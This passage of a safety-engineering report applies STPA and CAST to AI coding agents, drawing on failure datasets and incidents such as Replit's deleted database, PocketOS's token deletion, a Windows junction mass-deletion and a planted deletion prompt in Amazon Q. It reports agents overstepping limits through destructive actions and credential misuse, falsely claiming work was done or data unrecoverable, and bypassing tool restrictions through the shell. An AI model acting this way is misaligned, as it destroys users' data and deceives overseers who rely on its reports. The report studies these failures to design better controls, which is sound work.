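Other developers have proposed or built general policy engines for tool calls. *SMCP* (2026) describes an extension of MCP in which an engine evaluates each call by its risk and the sensitivity of the data, and either the agent or the tool service enforces the decision. A company that distrusts the agent would need the tool service to enforce it. Products such as Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit were also available by November 2026, but Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that a control can check only the actions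 that pass through the point where it is placed.

### Google's quota system

Software that changes production systems can cause this kind of accident even without a language model. Google's reliability engineers normally manage outages with error budgets, which limit how much a service may fail in a given period. They turned to STPA partly because error budgets make no sense for losses such as deleted data or a privacy breach, where the acceptable amount is zero. Their usual diagrams, which trace data between programs, had also grown too large to search for flaws. A diagram with more than 100 nodes doesn't show which component could cause a critical outage.

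The quota rightsizer, the program behind Google's 2021 outage, commits an unsafe control action when it reduces a quota below what the service needs. The engineers looked for scenarios that could lead to this, using four classes similar to Thomas's.

The most important scenario was in the class for wrong or missing feedback. The rightsizer took its figure for current usage from a complicated calculation that combined data from several collectors. If that figure was too low, the rightsizer would reliably cut the quota to match. Google's engineers had put a lot of work into the algorithm that adjusts quotas but understood the calculation behind its input less well. They report finding the same imbalance in other systems they analyse.

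The 2021 outage followed this path. The usage figure was wrong, and the delay of several weeks before the cut didn't help because the system didn't notify anyone about it. Two pieces of feedback were missing, a correct usage figure for the rightsizer and a warning for people, and either might have prevented the outage. But if the warning had justified the new quota with the same wrong figure, an engineer might have thought the cut was a sensible saving.

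Google doesn't say whether its engineers analysed the rightsizer before or after the outage. If they did so afterwards, knowing how the system failed would have made that scenario easier to find. Google makes a stronger claim for STPA, that it has since found similar problems in many other Google systems before they caused outages.

Google reports that each analysis took some engineer-weeks and that the work found hundreds of scenarios across some of its most complex systems. Engineers addressed them with a mix of quick fixes and planned redesign. Google's page on STAMP confirms that the company uses STPA, along with a related method for investigating past incidents, but it gives no results from a pilot. We can't tell how useful a week of analysis is without knowing how many scenarios were serious, or how many a conventional review would have found. The figures do suggest that the method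 is practical for a large company's critical systems.

### Using a language model to do the analysis

A few engineer-weeks may still be too much for an online shop. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried to reduce the work by having a language model draft much of the analysis for an app that recommends hiking trails. Starting from 20 kinds of stakeholder, they identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

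Judging the results took longer, and the team designed controls for only three of the 50 hazards. Some of the others do not meet the handbook's definition of a hazard. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing solution, so an analyst who accepts it has chosen a remedy before establishing the danger. A language model makes it easy to generate candidate hazards, but someone still has to reject the bad ones.

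A tool that drafts safety analyses can itself go wrong, such as by citing a safety standard that doesn't exist or sending out a report that failed the tool's own checks. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) therefore ran STPA on their own analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*. They treat five parts of it as separate controllers: the language model that drafts the analysis, the validators that check the draft, a voting harness that compares drafts from several models, an export gate that controls which reports leave the tool, and the engineer on call.

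This division is also useful for coding agents because it separates the component that writes from those that check, compare and release. The analysis produced eight constraints on the tool's machinery, and the team linked each to a place in the code.

| Constraint | Place in the code |
|---|---|
| Record every call to a model | Call log |
| Record the inputs and settings of every run | Run manifest, a file saved with the results |
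| Record the exact model and version | Run manifest |
| Keep only fingerprints of prompts and replies unless the engineer asks for the full text | Call log |
| Record which written principles governed the run | Run manifest |
| Compare the models' findings by meaning | Matching code in the voting harness |
| Export a report only after validation | Export gate |
| Treat the description of the system under analysis as data and ignore instructions in it | Input handling |

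Only two of the eight constraints clearly belong to one of the five controllers. The voting harness compares findings by meaning, and the export gate blocks a PDF or an email if the validators report any error. The engineer can override the gate but must give a written reason, which the manifest keeps. The first five constraints belong to record-keeping code that isn't one of the five controllers. Four of these can reveal a problem afterwards, such as a supplier changing its model without notice, but cannot stop it. The eighth constraint is the weakest because its listed mechanism, "prompt-injection resistance", is a goal with no explanation of how the code achieves it.

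The export gate is a good example of a control that works within a narrow scope. It always lets the tool write a plain-text report so the engineer can read and repair a failed analysis, but it does not stop the engineer from attaching that text to an ordinary email.

Tetteh and colleagues report that two strong models found all eight constraints when they ran the tool on its own design. That result is less impressive because the models' instructions included the eight constraints, and several of the instructions even told the models which unsafe control action to report. In a better test, with no written principles, a weaker pair of models still produced wording that matched six of the eight in one run and an average of 4.7 over three runs. The same pair matched none of the eight when it analysed a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system with the full principles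 in the prompt. So the models weren't just repeating their instructions, and some of the constraints seem to follow from the design of such a tool.

The team also ran the method on an assistant that reviews code, proposes patches and decides whether a pull request may merge. The strong models again matched all eight with the principles in the prompt. Two of the resulting constraints would suit many companies: the assistant must treat every pull request from outside as untrusted data, and any change of model or settings must have recorded approval.

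To ensure completeness, the tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. In the main analysis of the tool itself, a strong model filled all 156 slots and marked none as inapplicable. It may have invented entries just to fill slots. With four types per command, the 156 slots cover 39 commands. One of the types is stopping a command too soon, and it is unlikely that all 39 last long enough for that to happen.

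The amount of detail also varied widely between models. On the three hardware systems, the five models' counts ranged from about 45 unsafe control actions per system to about 183. No safety engineers have scored the results independently, and Tetteh and colleagues say the tool should support expert review, not replace it. A company that uses a model this way should at least try a second one and have someone who knows the system read both lists.

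### Does STAMP transfer to AI systems?

Earlier attempts to adapt STPA to AI mostly concerned where a language model, or a simpler learning system, belongs in a control structure. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three cases, none involving an agent: a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automated insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. STPA's four steps still applied, but an AI component did not always keep the same role. For example, the infection warning system gives advice if doctors may ignore it, but becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to act on its warnings. Under the resulting guideline, PHASE, analysts also look for losses that arise when an update changes a model's abilities but the safeguards stay the same.

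*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contains a table of reasons why people might lose control of a system that contains AI. Analysts can use the table as a list of prompts in the fourth step of STPA. For example, the AI may pursue a different goal from the one its designers intended, or the people in charge may depend on the system too much to switch it off, or may relax a rule because nothing has gone wrong yet. The table covers a simple arrangement in which people supervise a process that includes an AI. It does not cover AI systems that act as controllers themselves, as a coding agent does when it changes a database, or groups of agents.

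A more basic objection is that very capable AI may not be controllable at all, so a diagram of controllers and feedback would describe something that cannot exist. Barrett and colleagues reply that the analysis would still be useful if it showed designers that they could not control the system and should not build it. They leave open whether the method extends to systems far more capable than people. Rismani and colleagues similarly argue that, for agents, mapping who controls what can reveal what nobody controls.

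Those replies depend on the analyst noticing the missing control. STPA requires the analyst to establish what a controller believes about the process it controls, which is hard when the controller is a language model. Barrett and colleagues point out that engineers have long applied STPA to organisations, whose members are also hard to read and sometimes deceive their managers. They concede that an AI system may differ from a person in its speed and in the scale of deception it can carry out.

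Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that AI is so new that safety has to be reinvented for it. They draw on disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where some people knew about the danger but the organisation failed to act. Rushed work, bad incentives and poor communication are also common in technology companies, whether or not their products use AI. The argument is persuasive about organisations but gives weaker support for STPA in particular, because it rests on past accidents and not on a trial of STPA with AI systems.

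The doubt matters more for placing controls in some layers than in others. An analyst doesn't need to know how the model reasons to conclude that the agent's credential should not permit deletion. Deciding how closely a reviewer should read the agent's code is much harder, because it depends on what mistakes the model tends to make and how convincingly it explains them. Analysts can use STPA to identify that dependence, but not to learn how the model behaves.

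None of these studies tests whether STPA finds more than other methods on the same agent. Barrett and colleagues say they made no comparison, and Tetteh and colleagues list fault trees and similar methods as future work. The closest to a comparison is Mylius's 2025 analysis of a coding agent that might plant backdoors. According to Barrett and colleagues, it found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. However, almost any systematic checklist might do the same.

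*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame at Carnegie Mellon University that tested how complete an STPA is. One team used STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, to defend an agent-run group of surveillance drones. A second team, also using a form of STPA, looked for ways to attack. The defenders had not anticipated about half of the attackers' scenarios, and their list of hazards did not include a drone becoming uncontrollable. Because both teams used forms of STPA, the exercise cannot rank it against an alternative, but it does show that a careful STPA can miss a lot and that a second team can find some of what is missing.

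A fair comparison would give several teams the same coding agent, documents and number of hours. Some would use STPA, some a failure-based method and some an ordinary security review. The organisers would set aside each team's list of predicted failures for a year, then count how many of the agent's actual failures it included.

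## Failures that users of coding agents report

Analysts can check their predictions against the failures that users of coding agents report publicly on GitHub, where anyone can open an issue to describe a problem with a software project. Al Hasan and Biswas used these issues to find out how agents cause harm during ordinary work, when nobody is attacking them.

### From 16,586 issues to 547 failures

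The researchers searched the issue trackers of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code, and retrieved 16,586 issues. Three language models voted on which ones described a safety failure, which left 789 candidates. Three people then read the candidates and removed setup errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, and bugs with no operational effect. They confirmed 547 failures, about 3% of the retrieved issues. The filter favoured precision over completeness, so some real failures are probably among the 15,797 issues that the models rejected.

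To label the failures, the lead author drafted a set of categories from earlier research and 118 of the issues. Two other annotators practised on 100 issues and then labelled 30 and 39 on their own. Their agreement with the lead author, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1), was 0.93 and 1.00. Trained people can therefore apply the categories consistently, but the labels could still be wrong because all three annotators had only the user's account of what happened.

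The five largest categories are:

- Constraint violations, where the agent broke an explicit instruction: 221 incidents, or 40%
- Destructive operations, such as deleting code or data without permission: 134
- Authorisation bypasses, where the agent got around an access control: 100
- Lost context, where the agent forgot an earlier limit or worked from outdated information: 89
- Unsupported claims that the agent had done something: 86

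These add up to 630, more than the number of incidents, because one incident can have several labels. The researchers call the last category "deception" but say they use the word to describe the agent's output, without making any claim about its intent.

Of the 547 incidents, 326 were rated high or critical in severity. The 176 high-severity incidents were recoverable with a lot of manual work, while the 150 critical ones did immediate and irreversible harm. Data was lost in 170 incidents.

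More than 65% of the incidents happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that risk grows with an agent's freedom to change things. That is plausible, but developers may simply use agents for these tasks most often. If such tasks made up 65% of all agent work, they would be no more likely than others to lead to a reported incident. Some incidents may also count under both task types, because together the two have 142 destructive operations, eight more than the whole dataset.

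The most common contributing factor, found in 244 incidents, is "instruction prioritisation failure", in which the agent received an instruction but gave more weight to finishing the task. The next most common are failure to recognise that a file or credential was sensitive (141), false beliefs about the system (136), badly configured tools or programming interfaces (134), and shortcuts that hid an error without fixing it (122).

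The first factor nearly restates the failure it is supposed to explain. Public issues rarely include a full trace of the agent's actions, and several of the paper's examples rely on the agent's own explanation afterwards. In one, an agent that had commented out broken code wrote that it "was taking shortcuts". A model can produce a plausible explanation like this whether or not it is correct.

### An instruction to add code only

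In September 2025, a developer asked Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, to patch a live program on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's servers. The developer had told the agent only to add code, but it changed a configuration file called wrangler.toml, which stopped the system from starting.

When the developer pointed this out, the agent claimed to have reversed the change and said that a comparison of the file versions showed no differences, but the change was still there. The agent had also added a library for Amazon's storage service without checking that it would run on Cloudflare. It said the work was complete and pushed the code before the developer had checked it. The production system crashed, and the developer rolled it back and spent hours on repairs.

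Following the instruction would have prevented only part of this. Adding a library arguably counts as adding new code, so an agent that followed the instruction perfectly could still have crashed the system. A pipeline that started the changed program in a copy of Cloudflare's environment and blocked the release if the program failed would probably have caught both faults, without any information about the instruction.

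The false claim about the configuration file needs a different control. The harness could run the comparison and show the developer the result, instead of leaving the agent to describe it.

### A $2,400 database for 35 megabytes

Another developer asked Claude Code to set up infrastructure on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent did not check the size of the data, the price levels or what the developer already had. It created a database costing $375 a month and unnecessary duplicates of other services, without warning about the cost. The developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400 for an environment that should have cost about $30.

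The agent broke no explicit instruction here, and Azure carried out valid requests, but there was no constraint on spending and no feedback about it. The service layer can provide both with an account policy that blocks expensive database types and an alert when spending passes a limit. At roughly $400 a month, the environment cost about $13 a day, so an alert at $50 would have gone off on the fourth day. An alert is more useful here than for a deletion because the harm builds up slowly.

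Only two of the 547 incidents are labeled as oversized resources, which contradicts the paper's claim that this cause accounts for most of its 48 incidents of financial loss. The case is a good example of a missing constraint, but it is weak evidence of how agents usually waste money.

### Which layer could have stopped them

The table applies the six-part enforcement test to the five largest categories. Al Hasan and Biswas do not assign failures to layers, so this mapping is an inference from the categories' definitions and the published examples.

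| Failure | Constraint that would have stopped it | Layer able to enforce it | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | An agent may change only the files that the task allows | Harness: a sandbox makes all other files read-only | Broken instructions about design, style or ways of working |
| Destructive operation | An agent may delete or overwrite only what someone can restore | Service: the agent's credential cannot delete, and a separate account holds copies | Loss of work that exists only on the developer's machine |
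| Authorisation bypass | An agent may reach only what the task needs, whichever tool it uses | Harness for local files, through a sandbox that covers every tool; service for everything else, through narrow credentials | Misuse of what the task does need |
| Lost context | A limit set by the developer must hold for the whole session | Harness: it stores the limit as a rule outside the conversation | Forgotten facts and preferences that no rule can express |
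| Unsupported claim | Work counts as finished only when a check outside the agent has passed | Pipeline: it runs the tests itself and blocks the merge if they fail | Faults that the tests do not cover |

The table omits the model layer because that layer fails the independence test, so the table does not show how many of these failures a better model would avoid.

Constraint violations are the largest category and the hardest to match to a control. A sandbox can protect a configuration file, but in another case the developer had told the agent to keep the existing architecture of a data collection program, and no file permission can express that instruction. Hong and colleagues found that a program could enforce 74% of the requirements for agents with narrow jobs. The share is probably lower for coding agents, because users give them instructions about almost anything.

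Whether data can be recovered after a destructive operation depends largely on where it is stored. In one incident, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour session and compromised 23 days of work. Most of that work would have been recoverable if the developer had regularly pushed it to a repository whose history the agent could not rewrite. Without such copies, the only protection is on the developer's own machine, where agents usually run with all the developer's privileges.

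Controls in the harness only partly address failures caused by lost context. One agent relied on an instruction file that was eight days out of date, concluded that a website's login system was broken, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild it. A stored rule would not have helped, because the developer had never thought to forbid this. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend that tools require an agent to read the current state of the repository before a high-impact change. The harness can enforce this requirement, but the agent may still misunderstand what it reads.

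There is also weak evidence that agents are losing context less often. The researchers applied the lost-context label 16 times in October 2025 and 7 times in December, while the total number of labels rose from 99 to 179. They suggest this may be because newer models could process more text at once, but users rarely reported which version they had.

A harness could easily expose some of an agent's unsupported claims by comparing them with its own log. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) describes a Codex user whose agent claimed to have verified its work with a browser's developer tools. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of such a call. A log is less useful for checking a claim such as "the bug is fixed", which may be wrong even if the agent made every call it reports.

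### Models or harnesses

A company deciding between a better model and a better harness can't use this dataset to learn which of the two fails more often, because of how the researchers built it. They began with 19 systems and dropped six agent frameworks because the frameworks' issue trackers were full of tool-level problems, such as interface bugs and errors in the user's own environment. This was reasonable for a study of how models behave, but it removed many of the places where harness failures would appear.

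Al Hasan and Biswas examined 15 incidents to separate failures caused by the model from those caused by the software around it. They attributed nine to the model and six to the software, and called the result preliminary. Even if the 15 were a random sample of the dataset, the model's true share could be from about 36% to 80%.

In a second dataset, the harness plays a larger role. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness with no demonstrated impact. They identified the harness as a cause in 218 reports, the model in 168, and the user's review in 105. A report can have several causes, so these counts overlap.

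Several kinds of failure appear in both datasets. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which the model did not follow the user's instructions. In 38, the model ignored an instruction, and in 28, the harness had dropped the instruction while shortening a long conversation (some reports involve both). There were also 77 reports of authorisation bypasses in which a restriction on the harness's built-in tools did not cover the shell, so an agent could, for example, print a file that the built-in tool had refused to read.

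Misleading reports are also common in both. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction is known, and made false statements about the damage in 11%. Where the outcome is known, 40% of the harm was at least partly irreversible.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate populations, because the same incidents may well be in both datasets. Zhong and colleagues took 205 of their 290 reports from GitHub issues, and Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290, more than any other harness.

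The studies disagree about the harness mainly because they address different questions. When an agent deletes the wrong folder, Zhong and colleagues can attribute the failure to both the model, for choosing the command, and the harness, for not stopping it. Their 83 reports of weaknesses probably raise the harness's count further, since a user who finds a gap in a permission rule is reporting a harness fault even if no model has exploited it. Zhong and colleagues' way of counting is more useful for placing controls because it identifies the component that could have prevented the harm.

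A rigid control can lead users to turn it off. One person turned off delete protection in the coding tool Cursor so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had allowed actions to run without approval. Zhong and colleagues propose a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent cannot accept its own changes, and the user can review them together at the end instead of answering a prompt for each command.

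Even a careful reader of an issue report can blame the wrong component. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs* describes a Gemini CLI case in which the model sometimes returned an empty reply after reading many files. The harness then silently dropped the user's latest message and carried on, so the model would not have received that message on the next turn. To the user, this could easily look like the model ignoring an instruction.

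Researchers looking for engineering faults find them in the same trackers. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) draws on closed bug reports for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, while Al Hasan and Biswas excluded functional bugs that had no operational effect. To compare the two sources of failure, a company would need to classify every issue by the same rules and have access to the harness's logs.

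### Failures without successes

GitHub issues also don't show how many sessions went without a failure. The 547 incidents could come from a hundred thousand sessions or a hundred million, so the failure rate could vary by a factor of a thousand. Users report failures voluntarily, and they are much more likely to report an agent that deletes a month's work than one that ignores a request for shorter comments. Companies may deal with their own incidents privately.

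*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by starting from 20,574 real sessions, most of them unremarkable. A language model found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and the researchers checked samples by hand. Constraint violations were again the largest category, at 38%, and the agent's inaccurate reports about its own work made up 23%.

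In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust. Another 1,361 episodes caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. That is one hard-to-reverse case in about 1,870 sessions, so a company with 1,000 sessions a day would have one roughly every two days. By contrast, nearly 60% of the GitHub incidents were of high or critical severity, which suggests that people are much more likely to report serious failures.

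One of the 11 cases involved Terraform, a program that creates cloud resources from configuration files. A developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent's configuration change replaced the store of user accounts, which, according to the developer, destroyed existing users' data. The agent then proposed changes that would have deleted the store again. A cloud credential without permission to delete the store would have blocked both attempts, regardless of what the agent understood.

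The figure of 11 is uncertain because the language model's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64% of a test sample. When the researchers repeated the process on 500 sessions with another model, the share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%, but 2% of all the episodes would be about 320 cases. The sessions came from developers who had made their logs public, and the count omits failures that developers repaired without mentioning them.

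Tang and colleagues found that the rate at which developers had to correct their agents, measured per message, fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Constraint violations and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes, which suggests that agents improved faster at writing correct code than at respecting limits. Agents may still have broken instructions less often, because corrections fell overall.

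The lack of reported successes is an even greater problem for judging controls. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of agent failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses. The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents, but they are careful to claim only what their data can support. For 390 of the records, the sources contain no information on how any control performed.

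Among the incidents in their data in which a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 54% of records for fully autonomous agents and 8% for agents that needed a person's approval. This gap mostly reflects the different kinds of records in each group, so it is not good evidence that approval prevents most harm. For fully autonomous agents, 33 of 59 records came from real attacks or accidents, and 30 of those involved harm. For agents that needed approval, only two of 25 records came from real attacks or accidents, and both involved harm. The other 23 were weaknesses that researchers had disclosed or demonstrated, and almost no records of that kind involved harm in either group.

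Two records are far too few for a comparison. There may be so few because a developer who rejects a dangerous command has little reason to report it, so cases where an approval prompt worked may rarely appear in any collection of failures.

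## Incidents examined layer by layer

Most public reports of damage done by an agent leave out which controls were in place. A few incidents are better documented because the companies involved explained what their systems had allowed and what they changed afterwards. An analyst can study these with CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), the accident-investigation method that Leveson built on STAMP. CAST starts from a loss that has already happened, unlike STPA, which starts from possible losses.

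An investigator using CAST identifies the safety constraint that the system violated and draws the control structure as it was at the time of the incident. For each controller, the investigator then asks whether it could have enforced the constraint, what information it had, and why its control failed. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson warns against hindsight. A developer who did not check what a password gave access to presumably had reasons that are easy to overlook after a deletion, and the next developer may have the same ones.

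An agent's account of its own actions is much poorer evidence than the interviews investigators normally conduct with the people involved. Agents apologised in three of the incidents below, and one wrote that it had "panicked", according to SFist (2025). Such explanations, like those in users' issue reports, can be convincing without being true. A log of tool calls is better evidence of what the agent read and did, though it doesn't show why.

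### A code freeze in the conversation

Replit is an online platform where people build software with an AI agent. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build a web app for a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that the app, the agent and the database were all on Replit. After nine days of work, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, and returned to find that it had erased the database. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reports that the lost records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

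The agent then incorrectly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so rollback, Replit's function for restoring an earlier state, could not help. In an X post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said that the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

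The agent broke the rule that nothing may change production during a freeze. It had this rule only as an instruction, along with a standing directive to show every proposed change first. In many software teams, a freeze is a repository setting that blocks merges, so Lemkin had some reason to expect that declaring one would have an effect. But even that setting would not have protected the contacts, because a command sent straight to the database does not pass through the repository.

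The database had no information about the freeze. It accepted the command because the agent, though working in development, had access to production. Masad called this "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically that weekend. Fortune (2025) also lists improvements to rollback and a new planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. NDTV reports that Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised a post-mortem.

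Separating the databases is the stronger fix because it works however the agent interprets the word "freeze". The planning-only mode gives the harness a definite rule to enforce, but the user has to switch it on.

Neither change addresses the agent's false statement about rollback. Lemkin relied on the agent that had just deleted the data to tell him whether it could be recovered, and a more trusting user might have given up. Better information existed outside the conversation. The Stack quotes a description of rollback as restoring "any database changes". Replit could show the available restore points on the screen whenever an agent deletes data, without relying on the agent to report them.

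### Nine seconds and an account-wide token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, it lost its production database. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in a public post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By Crane's account, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. The agent looked for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single web request. Within nine seconds, this deleted the production database and the backups stored in the same volume.

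On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane had alerted Railway within 10 minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

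In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and reports that the customer, PocketOS, has all its data back. Railway keeps separate offsite backups in case of disasters such as a data centre fire. But the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. For more than a day, nobody at PocketOS could count on the data having survived, and its customers worked as though three months of records were gone.

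CAST's questions give the following picture of the controllers.

| Controller | What it knew | Why its control failed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The task, the credential error and the token it had found; whether it knew that the volume held production data is unclear | Its rules against guessing and against destructive commands were only instructions |
| Cursor's harness | The text of the web request | Cursor advertises guardrails against destroying production, but they did not stop this request |
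| Railway's API | That the token was valid for the whole account | It deleted volumes at once, without a delay or a confirmation |
| PocketOS | That it had created the token to manage web domains | It kept the token where the agent could find it, unaware that the token could also delete volumes |
| Railway's designers | That their dashboard delayed the same deletion by 48 hours | They had left the API immediate, as existing scripts expected |

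The last row matters most. Railway already had a good control against accidental deletion, but it covered only people who used the dashboard. An agent can bypass the dashboard by sending requests directly to the API, and Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on both. Railway left the API without this control because automated deployment scripts relied on commands taking effect immediately. That was sensible then, since a script runs the same command every time.

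Press accounts and the companies involved disagree about how the agent got into production. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says PocketOS had allowed the agent to work with production-level access, and Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the model access to the production environment. Both companies say the agent found a token. Crane says it was in an unrelated file, and Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes a long-lived, account-scoped token on a developer's machine. The companies' version is better evidence because they had the records and neither gains from agreeing with the other. PocketOS had left a token with production access where the agent could find it, without deciding to give the agent that access.

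Crane describes the token by its purpose, as one for custom domains, while Railway describes the same token by its access, as account-scoped. The companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer one. Crane says every Railway token is "effectively root", with no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including one for a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway's token page did not make the right choice obvious.

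A token that covered fewer resources might not have prevented the PocketOS deletion. If the domains belonged to the production service, a token for managing them would have needed access to production. In that case, only a limit on operations, such as "may change domains, may not delete volumes", would have allowed the intended job and blocked the deletion. Railway lists permissions of that kind for outside applications that act on a user's behalf, but it describes its ordinary tokens only by the accounts, workspaces and projects they cover. After the incident, users on Railway's forum were still asking for scoped keys in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread started by sungkhum.

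The agent's written "confession" drew much of the attention, and parts of it can be checked. In it, the agent quotes a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them, and Crane confirms that this matches Cursor's documented instructions. But the request to Railway was not a git command, so the agent arguably followed that rule literally while doing something far worse. The agent's claim that it "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging cannot be checked in the same way. The confession adds little to what the incident already shows, which is that the instructions did not prevent the deletion.

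A filter in the harness might have caught this command, because the word "volumeDelete" was in the request body. Another deletion three months later was harder to spot. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's production database. The agent ran "prisma migrate diff", which compares versions of a database's structure, and named production as the scratch database for the comparison. Prisma empties its scratch database before use, so all 22 tables were reset. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources. A deny rule for "drop" or "delete" would not have matched that command, but a read-only database login would have blocked the reset.

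Railway has since extended the dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. The delay protects data only if the token used to delete the data cannot also shorten the delay. Crane had asked for more: a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete, tokens limited by operation, backups stored in a separate place, and published recovery times. On tokens, Railway promised only to reconsider how its page presents them, so an agent that finds an old account-wide token could still do considerable damage that delaying deletions would not prevent.

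### The folders that led somewhere else

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds from a live project, a program for analysing historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had given the agent 11 repair tasks and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

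Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that an existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk. These led to the working project, and the script followed them and deleted files there. The script logged 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were files in the old mirror.

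The script also damaged the folder where Git, the version-control program, keeps a project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no current copy in a remote repository, and neither Antipov nor SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports any recovery.

The only source for all of this is one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale. The mechanism is credible, though, because Anthropic had found the same mistake in Claude Code. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.204 to v2.1.205 Major Updates* (2026) lists a fix released on 8 July. Before the fix, when Claude Code on Windows deleted a worktree (an extra working copy of a repository) that contained junctions, it could also delete files outside the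 worktree.

That repair could not help in September because it corrected the deletion routine inside the harness, and the agent had written a new routine with the same flaw. An agent that can write programs can recreate almost any bug fixed in its harness, so the protection has to apply to whatever program does the deleting.

The agent had been told that work on the mirror must leave the original files unchanged, which is the online shop's first constraint applied to a disk. Judging by its script, it was trying to delete only the mirror, so it misunderstood the disk rather than disregarding the instruction. Better wording would probably have made no difference.

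A permission rule in the harness that allowed deletions only in the mirror's folder could have failed in the same way as the script. Every path the script used would have begun with that folder's name, including the 614 that led out of it. An operating system's sandbox generally checks where a file really is, so it would have refused those deletions. But Claude Code's built-in shell sandbox does not support native Windows, according to Anthropic's documentation, which recommends running the agent in WSL2 (a Linux system inside Windows), a container or a virtual machine.

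Many Reddit users blamed the developer for keeping no remote copy. That was harsh on someone who was using Git and had asked for work on copies only, but they were right that the missing remote copy was the problem. The Git history was on the same disk, under the same user account, as the files it was meant to protect. PocketOS's volume backups had the same weakness.

In a smaller case from November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered them from Dropbox's version history. The deletion was no more careful than the one in September, but this case ended better because Dropbox kept the earlier versions on its own servers, where Claude couldn't reach them.

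### An attacker in the release process

In July 2025 an outsider got malicious code into an official release of the extension that adds Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, to the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*, the attacker added the code to the extension's public repository on 13 July, and Amazon unknowingly published it in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. The code contained a prompt instructing the agent to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon noticed suspicious activity on 23 July and released a clean version the next day.

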